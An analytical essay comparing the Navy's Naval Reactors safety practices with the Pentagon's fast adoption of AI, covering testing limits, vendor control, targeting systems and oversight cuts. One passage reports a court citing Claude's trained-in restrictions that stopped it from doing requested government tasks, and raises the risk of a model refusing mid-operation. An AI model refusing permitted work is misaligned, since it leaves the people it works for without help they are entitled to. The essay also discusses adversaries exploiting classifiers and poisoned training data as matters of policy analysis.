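War changes the mix of situations a system faces, and an enemy, unlike a reactor fault, can deliberately create the ones that engineers tested least. An opponent who discovers that a classifier misses trucks under a certain kind of netting will put that netting on every truck. The average failure rate then means little, and testers need 30,000 trials of each kind of situation instead of 30,000 in total. With 50 kinds, they need 1.5 million trials, and any situation that nobody thought of would still be untested.

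Khlaaf and Myers West object to the common shortcut of judging a model by its scores on general puzzles and examinations. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its intended use, and that no test exists for a "generic" vehicle. Their objection extends to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, because it finds faults without measuring how often they will occur in a given job. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is too strong, since current models handle many problems unlike any they trained on. But military testers need to know which new problems a model will get wrong, and nobody can say that in advance.

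Updates make the problem worse. At Sizewell B, the rule was to find and fix the fault after any failure, then start a new run. Littlewood and Wright calculate that if the first failure comes on the 1,000th trial, the repaired system should pass 5,635 more rather than the original 4,602 (one fewer than the standard method requires), because an early failure is evidence that the whole system is less reliable. If the failure comes on the last trial of the original run, another 2,033 are enough.

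Their method assumes that the repair does not introduce a new fault. That may be reasonable for a few corrected lines of code. After retraining, nobody can rule out a new fault, so the earlier trials lose most of their value and the count of trials restarts from zero. If a developer updated its model four times a year, testers would need to run 120,000 new trials annually. They could easily rerun the old questions, but a developer who has seen them may have tuned the model to pass.

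Butler and Finelli show that testing quickly becomes impractical as reliability requirements get stricter. Aircraft controls may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. At that pace, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

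Butler and Finelli also reject having several programs vote, because the method relies on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But they cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes from them.

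Their argument was about ultra-reliable systems, which they defined as failing less than once in 10 million hours. One failure in 10,000 uses is a looser requirement for any system that people use more often than about once every six weeks. They also accepted that testers could prove a slow system's reliability quickly if a computer could run the trials much faster than real life. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their own paper from the same period and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the answers are marked correctly. A language model can answer 30,000 questions in an afternoon, so for most military uses testers will be short of realistic questions and trustworthy marking, not time.

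An opaque system can therefore still be tested, but assurance has to depend more on the results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety equipment, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while accepting that the highest reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Naval Reactors never had to rely on trials alone. Its engineers ran a prototype for months rather than for 30,000 voyages because they knew from physics which conditions were worst and could test those. Safety margins depend on the same knowledge. A designer can make a pipe thicker than the known loads require, but a classifier has no equivalent dimension to increase, and changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can change its answer.

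### Who holds the model

Opacity takes away the knowledge that technical ownership requires, but a navy can still keep responsibility and, if its contracts allow, authority. Responsibility is the easiest to keep, because a navy can name one person who answers for an AI system. Lewis recommended in 2019 that the US Navy designate such a point of responsibility.

A government office that does not understand a product it is buying can ordinarily ask the contractor's engineers. The engineers behind an opaque model do not fully know why it works either, so even a demanding customer could question them at length and get mostly test results.

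Vendor control of the model is a separate problem. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the customer may be unable to confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month. If the vendor keeps the training data, the customer cannot check whether the examples included desert or snow, or whether someone inserted false ones. And if the vendor controls updates, it can put the customer's 30,000 trials out of date whenever it changes the model.

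All of this depends on the contract. A navy can insist on its own copy of the weights, run it on its own machines and refuse every change it has not tested. That would be close to the old practice of keeping the S5W reactor in service for well over a decade, and it would give people time to learn one system's weaknesses. But the navy would go without the vendor's improvements, and one that wants to adopt AI quickly may not be willing to wait. Owning the weights would also not be enough to explain how the system works.

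Khlaaf and Myers West warn that commercial and military models are not properly separated, so an attacker who tampers with a public model or its data may also compromise the military version. They quote Jane Rathbun, as the Navy's chief information officer, calling commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases". They add that company secrecy and military classification together keep independent reviewers out. Naval Reactors' safety reports are classified too, but it sends them to the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee.

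A careful office could still review an AI system much as headquarters reviews a worn valve. A named engineer would write the recommendation, specialists would object in writing, and someone would keep the letter for twenty years. But the engineer can explain why a worn valve is safe to leave in service, and for the AI system could only record that it passed its tests, and under what conditions.

### A reactor mechanic's assistant and a list of targets

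How much these losses matter depends on the job. In February 2026 Greenbaum and Freschi, two Navy lieutenants who had served in aircraft carrier reactor departments, proposed a modest job for AI. *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* describes a mechanic with a noisy coolant pump who spends hours searching manuals, old repair records and vibration readings before he can start work. Finding the right part number alone can take hours.

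They want to give the mechanic a small language model, with between 1 billion and 10 billion weights, on a rugged laptop with no outside connection. Software would divide the ship's manuals, logs and repair histories into short passages and index them by meaning. When he described the symptoms, the program would find the most relevant passages and the model would write an answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A second window would show the pages it had used, so that he could check each recommendation.

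Their plan would keep much of Naval Reactors' usual control. The office would manage the training and the library, partly to keep out false data, and send ships a fresh copy each month. Sailors could add their own repair notes, but the model would not be trained on them. Crews in training at Charleston and at the New York prototype would try the model first. Naval Reactors would certify how people may use it, and it would only advise.

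Greenbaum and Freschi claim too much when they write that retrieval removes "the danger of hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The title of the paper they cite says only that retrieval reduces hallucination. Showing the sources helps a sailor catch an invented instruction, but not a missing one. Their model would also draft the list of valves to close before work begins. If it left out a valve, every page on the screen could be correct while the mechanic opened a pipe still under pressure.

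Bad records would be another weakness, because a model given *Hampton*'s falsified chemistry logs would use them as confidently as genuine ones. The monthly updates to the library would also change the model's answers even if its weights stayed the same, so a strict tester would restart the test count every month.

They expect critics to object that sailors will stop learning the plant, and answer that sailors learn very little from hours of searching for a page. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on reactor mechanics. The Navy could test it at Charleston by giving the assistant to half of a class and then examining the whole class without it.

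Civilian plants are exploring similar tools. NEUP (2026), the Energy Department's programme for nuclear research at universities, describes a project to have a language model sort a power station's repair orders by priority. The model would use the plant's own risk calculations and give experts a reason for each ranking. The researchers will also study whether the tool still works when moved to a nearly identical reactor, a question that engineers could mostly answer for a pump from its drawings.

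Target nomination is a far harder case. Khlaaf and Myers West, drawing largely on press investigations, describe how the Israeli military used AI systems in Gaza to recommend people and buildings for attack. General-purpose models made errors in transcribing and translating intercepted calls, and their output could feed into other systems. One program used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children without phones. The Israeli military has said that its analysts check targets independently.

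Each step in such a chain adds a chance of error. If translation, identification and the civilian estimate were each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86 percent of the time.

| | Reactor maintenance assistant | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Usually in a manual, or visible once the pump is open | Often in dispute, and sometimes never known |
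| Conditions of use | The same few plants for decades | Different in every war, and changing within it |
| Deliberate deception | Unlikely, apart from tampering with the library | Constant, since the enemy gains from every error |
| Time for checking | Usually hours | Sometimes minutes |
| Harm from an error nobody catches | Wasted work, or an injury during a repair | The deaths of people who were not targets |

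Both systems could be built around the same small model, which would be equally opaque in each. The maintenance assistant is easier to trust because the reactor plant around it is familiar and a mechanic can check its advice without relying on the model.

### People and metals are opaque too

Nobody can derive a reactor operator's behaviour from the structure of his brain, so Naval Reactors chooses operators carefully, teaches them and examines them. It lets them stand watch after far fewer than 30,000 trials, and it seems fair to ask why a model should face a stricter test than a 20-year-old sailor. In some ways a model is the better candidate, because it could be given a ship's oral examination thousands of times, and the copy that passed would be identical to the copy on every other ship.

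But examiners know how people fail, so an examiner who hears a sailor explain decay heat correctly can infer a good deal about what else he understands. A model's good answer supports a weaker inference, because a model can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easier one. Identical copies of a model also share every weakness, just as reactors of one design do. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. They go too far if they mean that the comparison is useless, because a commander who must choose between a model and a tired analyst needs to know which makes fewer mistakes.

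Metals are another precedent. Engineers built boilers and bridges long before physicists could explain the strength of steel, and Rickover's staff learned to use zirconium mainly by testing it. On this view, AI is at a similar early stage, and experience will again come before theory. The comparison works best where a small sample represents the whole. A metallurgist can test a strip from a batch of steel and trust the rest, and a slightly heavier load usually bends a beam only slightly more.

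Steel also surprised engineers. During the Second World War, some American Liberty cargo ships cracked in cold water, and a few broke in two, because their steel turned brittle at low temperatures and their welded hulls let cracks spread. Engineers found the cause and changed the steel and the design, but only after ships had broken. The temperature at which the steel turned brittle was easy to measure once somebody thought of it, whereas nobody yet knows what the equivalent measurement would be for a language model.

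### A simple limit around an opaque part

A better answer to opacity may be to put the system inside a limit that people understand. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, engineers needed to show only that the software failed less than once in 1,000 emergencies, because a simple second system without software could also shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Strigini put the requirement for the station's protection system at one failure in 10 million emergencies, presumably counting that backup. No feasible test of the software alone could have shown such a low failure rate.

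The same arrangement would suit the maintenance assistant. Whatever the model recommended, the existing rules on isolating pipes and inspecting repairs would still apply, and the reactor's protection system could still shut it down. These safeguards do not depend on the model being right, so the Navy could safely accept a much higher error rate than one in 10,000. This would no longer hold if crews came to trust the model and skipped the checks.

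Commanders can also confine an AI targeting system to a marked area or a set period, or bar it from nominating listed hospitals and schools. These rules are simple enough to verify and would prevent some disasters, but they work only for harm that someone can define in advance by place, time or a name on a list. A reactor's protection system can rely on a measured temperature, but no instrument can measure whether a man in a car is a fighter. Getting that wrong is the most likely mistake for a targeting system inside its permitted area. Human approval is another possible limit, provided that the approver has evidence from another source and time to examine it.

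## How fast the US military is adopting AI, and what that leaves of the three properties

Commanders can check an AI system's advice only if the schedule leaves them time, and US military leaders want a shorter schedule. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025), signed a strategy to make the department an "AI-first" force. His six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), is the clearest official account of fast-tracking, which means fielding a system sooner by cutting, overlapping or waiving the usual review and testing.

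### Deadlines and waivers

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One develops software agents that support decisions in battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial language models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Each project has a single leader who answers for it and reports progress every month. Each also had to give its intended users a first demonstration within six months. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which coordinates the work, ranks the department's AI projects by speed and impact.

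Other orders in the memorandum apply across the department:

- The newest commercial models must be available to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying models.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove includes test and evaluation.
- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use".
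- Officials who refuse the office's requests for data have seven days to justify it, and military exercises that make no serious use of AI face a review of their funding.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

These are orders, so they are better evidence of what the department's leaders want than of what its staff have done. But the 30-day rule alone conflicts with the way Naval Reactors learned about its plants. The Navy kept the S5W reactor in service for decades, while Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". One demanding use could require checking 30,000 answers, which would occupy about 60 technicians full-time for all 30 days, and then the next model would arrive. The department could do that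 much checking for a few important uses, or wherever a computer can mark the answers, but hardly for everything.

### The testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether it works in realistic combat conditions. The armed services run the tests, and the office approves the test plans for large programmes and reports the results to Congress. The office's role resembles the NRC's outside review of new reactor designs, except that it also covers tests of the finished weapon.

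In a 27 May memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He cited an internal review that found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times (2025) reported that the office had 94 people before the order. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns against government waste and misconduct, Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

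The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, measured the effect in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table uses the report's figures for authorized civilian posts. The "warfare areas" are the four teams that follow individual weapons in the air, at sea, on land and in space.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
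| Of these, in the four warfare areas | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per warfare-area post | 4.3 | 10.2 | 6.2 |

The shorter list makes the effect of the staff cuts look smaller. With the old list of 265 programmes, each post would have had nine or ten to follow in January 2026. The staff cuts may not fully explain the shorter list, which had several causes.

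Staff told GAO that they had taken on weapons outside their fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive equipment with unrecorded faults. They had an interest in saying so, but GAO also concluded that the office's capacity had fallen. It found that the reorganization had simplified some procedures, too. Within seven months the office regained 15 posts, and its cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts.

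The cuts matter most for weapons that contain AI. The office mainly follows large programmes, so it would probably never have reviewed a chatbot or much of the software headquarters buy quickly. Its staff also worried that the services might use the "middle tier", a faster purchasing route, to avoid some tests.

A second GAO audit, of 14 October 2026, dealt directly with AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six had found risks in using their system in operations. Four said the system's requirements did not match the department's six 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it was fielded.

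The six officials who found risks may be the least worrying, since Rickover distrusted reports that contained no problems. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards the principles. The sample is so small that, even if GAO had drawn it at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The answer about monitoring still matters, because a fast adopter relies on finding faults after fielding that it did not look for before.

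### Rules for autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action face stricter rules than other AI. Under the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), senior officials must approve some of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires hardware and software testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it requires training too, so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

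As written, this is the closest the department comes to Rickover's demand that operators know why as well as what. But the passage only requires training that operators use, without proof that each of them has learned it. Operators of an opaque system could learn far more about its limitations than about how it works.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The Deputy Secretary can waive most of it in cases of urgent military need, so either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or some had received waivers. Congress now requires the department to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

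The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be in force. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes. Otherwise, a program could nominate hundreds of targets for a person to approve in seconds and might never undergo the review required for a single autonomous drone.

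The directive is also department policy, so a later Secretary can rewrite it. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put review and verification of such weapons into law. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

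### Who can refuse

At Naval Reactors, the engineer who knows most about a valve writes the decision about it, and a specialist who disagrees can take the objection to the director. The Department of War has shifted more of the burden of explanation to the person who refuses. In a 28 September 2026 memorandum on drone defences, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. One service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

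This could discourage refusals, because approving takes less effort. But it forces officials to make formal written objections, which the NASA engineers who shared their worries about *Columbia* by email did not do. Rickover would probably have liked the memorandum's requirements that each approval step have a responsible owner and that a delivery count as a success only if operators have the training and permission to use the system lawfully and safely.

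The Barrier Removal Board is harder to reconcile with Naval Reactors' approach. After the *Columbia* accident, investigators recommended that only an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule be able to waive technical requirements. Hegseth gave the power to waive them to a board meant to speed up AI adoption.

Congress has kept some limits that the board cannot waive. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, discusses Hegseth's demand for wartime speed alongside the binding requirements of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. A manager who has to satisfy both needs to know which rules are statutes, because nobody can waive those to meet a deadline.

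The company that makes a model may know more about its weaknesses than the military does, and a dispute with Anthropic tested whether such a company can refuse certain military uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the department use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and it argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

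On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to restrictions trained into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. He thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. In August a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on safety.

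The department's worry resembles the lesson of *Thresher*, whose reactor shut down to protect itself when the crew needed power. A model that refuses in the middle of an operation could also lead to deaths. Rickover would never have let Westinghouse decide where *Nautilus* might sail, so the department can fairly claim that the government, not the vendor, should decide how to use a weapon.

But Naval Reactors could overrule its contractors because its own engineers understood the plant well enough to judge their objections. After *Thresher*, the same office understood both the reactor and the new restart procedure. In the Anthropic dispute, the company knew more about its model, while the department knew more about its operations. The judges ruled on whether the law allowed the exclusion and did not have to decide whether the model was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

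Other vendors have watched Anthropic lose its contracts and may soften the doubts they express. A laboratory working for Naval Reactors, by contrast, loses nothing by passing on its engineers' objections. The majority answered that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for expressing an opinion, so a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" could still warn that a use is unsafe. The public will mostly not know whether vendors give such warnings.

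The department does not depend on any one company. In May 2026 it announced agreements with seven others, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Good Morning America, 2026). Hegseth's strategy also requires that other companies be able to replace parts of an AI system without the original contractor's help. That gives the government more control over its suppliers than it usually has with a finished product, but it also makes frequent changes easier.

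The department's rules are stricter for software written with AI help. Since 8 September 2026, developers have had to treat code from an AI model as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that developers remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. Much like SUBSAFE's rules, these require a named person to answer for each part and a record that others can check. They work because a reviewer can read code line by line, even if an opaque model wrote it.

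### Who takes the examination

GenAI.mil is the widest use of AI in the department so far. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people, about 43 percent of its intended users, had used it. That is eight times as many people as Naval Reactors has ever trained to run a reactor.

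Most of those 1.3 million people do not need a reactor operator's training, since a wrong sentence in a memo harms nobody. But the strategy measures success by how much people use the systems and what they achieve with them, and it does not require users to show that they can recognize a wrong answer. Its section on people covers hiring, pay and plans for developing talent.

Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours now takes five, because a model drafts it from the relevant papers. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If the saving applied to every one, it would free about 270,000 hours a year, the work of some 150 people.

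Staff who spend 200 hours on a report also learn its subject, and they may notice that two papers disagree. Much of that time may have gone to formatting and searching, which teach little. But Congress uses some of these reports to oversee the department, and at Naval Reactors the person who signs a letter has to be able to defend every line.

Specialist training is further along. The Navy created an enlisted career in robotics in 2024. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memorandum of 30 November 2026 set a deadline of 4 December for directing all the services on career fields in robotics. In October the Naval Academy announced a separate school for computing, cybersecurity, "super intelligence" and robotics, according to Soldier Systems (2026). These changes could produce officers who know AI well, but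 the first students to spend four years at the school will not graduate before 2030. By then the models they first studied will be several generations old, so the school will have to teach principles that still apply to newer models.

### Does speed destroy the properties?

Critics of fast-tracking can argue that wide margins, expert owners and trained operators all take time to develop. If fast-tracking removes that time and the department has no substitute for it, its AI systems will have none of the qualities that Naval Reactors credits for its record. Defenders have a serious answer to each part of this argument.

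The three properties do not need a slow schedule. They can begin in a hurried project like *Nautilus*, run by Rickover, who was as impatient with slow offices as Hegseth is. Rickover overlapped the work on the prototype and the ship, but he still tested the plant at full scale before *Nautilus* sailed. Hegseth listed testing as an obstacle alongside contracting and hiring, and waiving a test is a different risk from overlapping it with production.

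Critics must also count the cost of delay. Drones have caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine by one estimate, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A base without a defence against drones may lose people while engineers perfect one. Suppose that *t* months of further testing would lower the chance of a harmful failure in each use from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Let *H* be the harm from one failure, *L* the monthly losses from not having the system, and *n* the number of uses before somebody would find and fix the same faults in service. Waiting is then worthwhile if

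*n*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H* > *tL*

A hypothetical drone defence has a 1 percent chance of firing at a friendly aircraft in each engagement, and two months of testing would cut that to 0.2 percent. Without testing, crews would use the system 100 times before anyone corrected it, so testing would save 0.8 aircraft on average. If drones destroy the equivalent of one aircraft a month, two would be lost during testing, and the commander should field the system now. Testing is the better choice if drones destroy only one every ten months, because the expected loss during testing would be 0.2 aircraft.

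So the argument for speed is strong in a war and for a system that meets an urgent threat. But Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which in effect gives *L* its wartime value for every system, including those nobody urgently needs. The value of *n* matters just as much, because a force that watches its systems closely finds faults after a few uses and can safely field the systems earlier. The three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems could not use that argument for fielding them early.

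Another defence is that most AI systems cannot fail as a reactor can, so it would be wasteful to treat every chatbot like a reactor core. Naval Reactors itself applies its strictest rules to the propulsion plant, not to the whole ship. This is a good defence of most uses of GenAI.mil. But the strategy applies the same 30-day rule and waiver board to office software and to software that helps plan strikes. Rare errors can also add up. If 1.3 million people each asked one question a day and one answer in 10,000 were seriously wrong, there would be 130 serious errors daily, and the department would depend on its users to catch them.

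Weapons have already failed this way with simpler software. In 2003, during the Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Their training had made them less likely to question it.

The best defence of fast adoption is that a military service can move quickly and still have a protected office, as the Navy had Rickover's in the late 1940s. The Department of War could give one office the engineers, authority and time to be careful with its most dangerous AI systems while everyone else moves fast.

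The testing office shows how much protection such an office would need. It has had a basis in statute since 1983, yet one memorandum cut two-thirds of its civilian posts. The law protected its duties but not its staff. No single Secretary could do the same to the director of Naval Reactors. The testing office also has less power. It can report that a weapon does not work but cannot stop the Secretary from fielding it.

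Congress has also ordered the creation of a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report by 31 January 2027, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Its members are senior officials with other jobs. Rickover thought that when a committee shares responsibility, no one is responsible.

### The new autonomous warfare command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which resembles Naval Reactors more closely. A four-star officer would lead it, as at Naval Reactors, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" over buying and developing drones and other robots. Owen West and Max Strasiser are setting it up and report directly to Hegseth. West is a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who led the development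 of unmanned systems. They aim to have the command working by 1 October 2027.

It might give one organization lasting responsibility for autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That would put money, people and testing under one commander, much as Naval Reactors does. But the command would then evaluate the weapons it was hurrying to buy. Naval Reactors relies on long-established habits to manage the same conflict, and a new command would have to develop those habits while meeting a one-year deadline.

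Its legal protection is also uncertain. Vincent reports that if Congress does not act, the Secretary can delegate whatever authority he has. A later Secretary could revoke that delegation.

### Proposals for an AI Rickover

People in and around the Navy have suggested copying Naval Reactors for AI since at least the late 2010s, but they mean quite different things by it.

Connor McLemore, a naval aviator, and Eric Jimenez, a nuclear submarine officer, wrote *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* for War on the Rocks just after the Defense Department set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They complained that the Navy's work on AI was small, scientific and slow, and wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to appoint one determined leader, with authority over the organization, its training and its personnel, to get an AI weapon to the fleet. The new centre would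 give this leader a second source of authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission had for Rickover.

McLemore and Jimenez open their essay with Rickover's call for "courageous impatience" and use him mainly as a model of getting things done, but they also copy his approach to training. Sailors would learn the basic theory of AI, then the particular system, and the school would teach them not to trust algorithms blindly. The essay also recognizes the *Thresher* problem. Switching off an AI system in a confused situation may be the safest way to avoid hitting friends or civilians, but not the safest course in the middle of a fight, so operators need enough knowledge to choose.

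The essay leaves out technological conservatism almost entirely, calling for no equivalent of the land prototype and no rule against sending untried systems to sea. It also weakens ownership, since it expects private companies to remain the leaders in AI. Military staff would oversee the weapons, but people outside the government would know most about them. The essay also overstates the nuclear fleet's record by crediting it with 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident", since the programme itself counts small ones every year.

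Lewis wrote his 2019 plan for the branch of the Navy staff where McLemore and Jimenez worked, but he emphasized safety. Besides a named point of responsibility, he wanted regular experiments with AI at sea, a rigorous process for assessing them, and changes to tactics based on the results. He argued that the department was treating safety as a matter of ethics, and that preventing civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces or accidental escalation requires different experts.

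Lewis's plan copies the way Naval Reactors learns from experience, and his experiments serve some of the purposes of a prototype. The plan would make one person responsible for managing risks, but its main recommendations do not give that person the sources of Naval Reactors' power, such as authority to stop a system, a long term in office and a staff of engineers. Lewis looked to industry and universities for help with the technical risks, but they could not explain opaque models either.

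The department has since carried out parts of both proposals, mostly those about speed. In 2022 it merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into the office that now tracks Hegseth's projects. Each of those projects has a single accountable leader, as McLemore and Jimenez wanted, and every service had to name an officer to lead the integration of AI. But these leaders answer for results and schedules, and the strategy doesn't require any of them to refuse an unsafe system. The department now experiments constantly, as Lewis recommended. Hegseth wants feedback from the experiments within days, mainly so that developers can send out updates faster.

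On safety, the department wrote principles, the route Lewis had warned about. The division that teaches them had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had hired three, and GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the other posts, according to KJZZ. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

The two lieutenants who proposed an AI assistant for reactor mechanics would put Naval Reactors in charge of it, so they did not ask for a new Rickover. Their plan would keep much of the office's existing ownership, training and caution. It would also limit the AI to work that the office understands, and Naval Reactors has no expertise in choosing targets.
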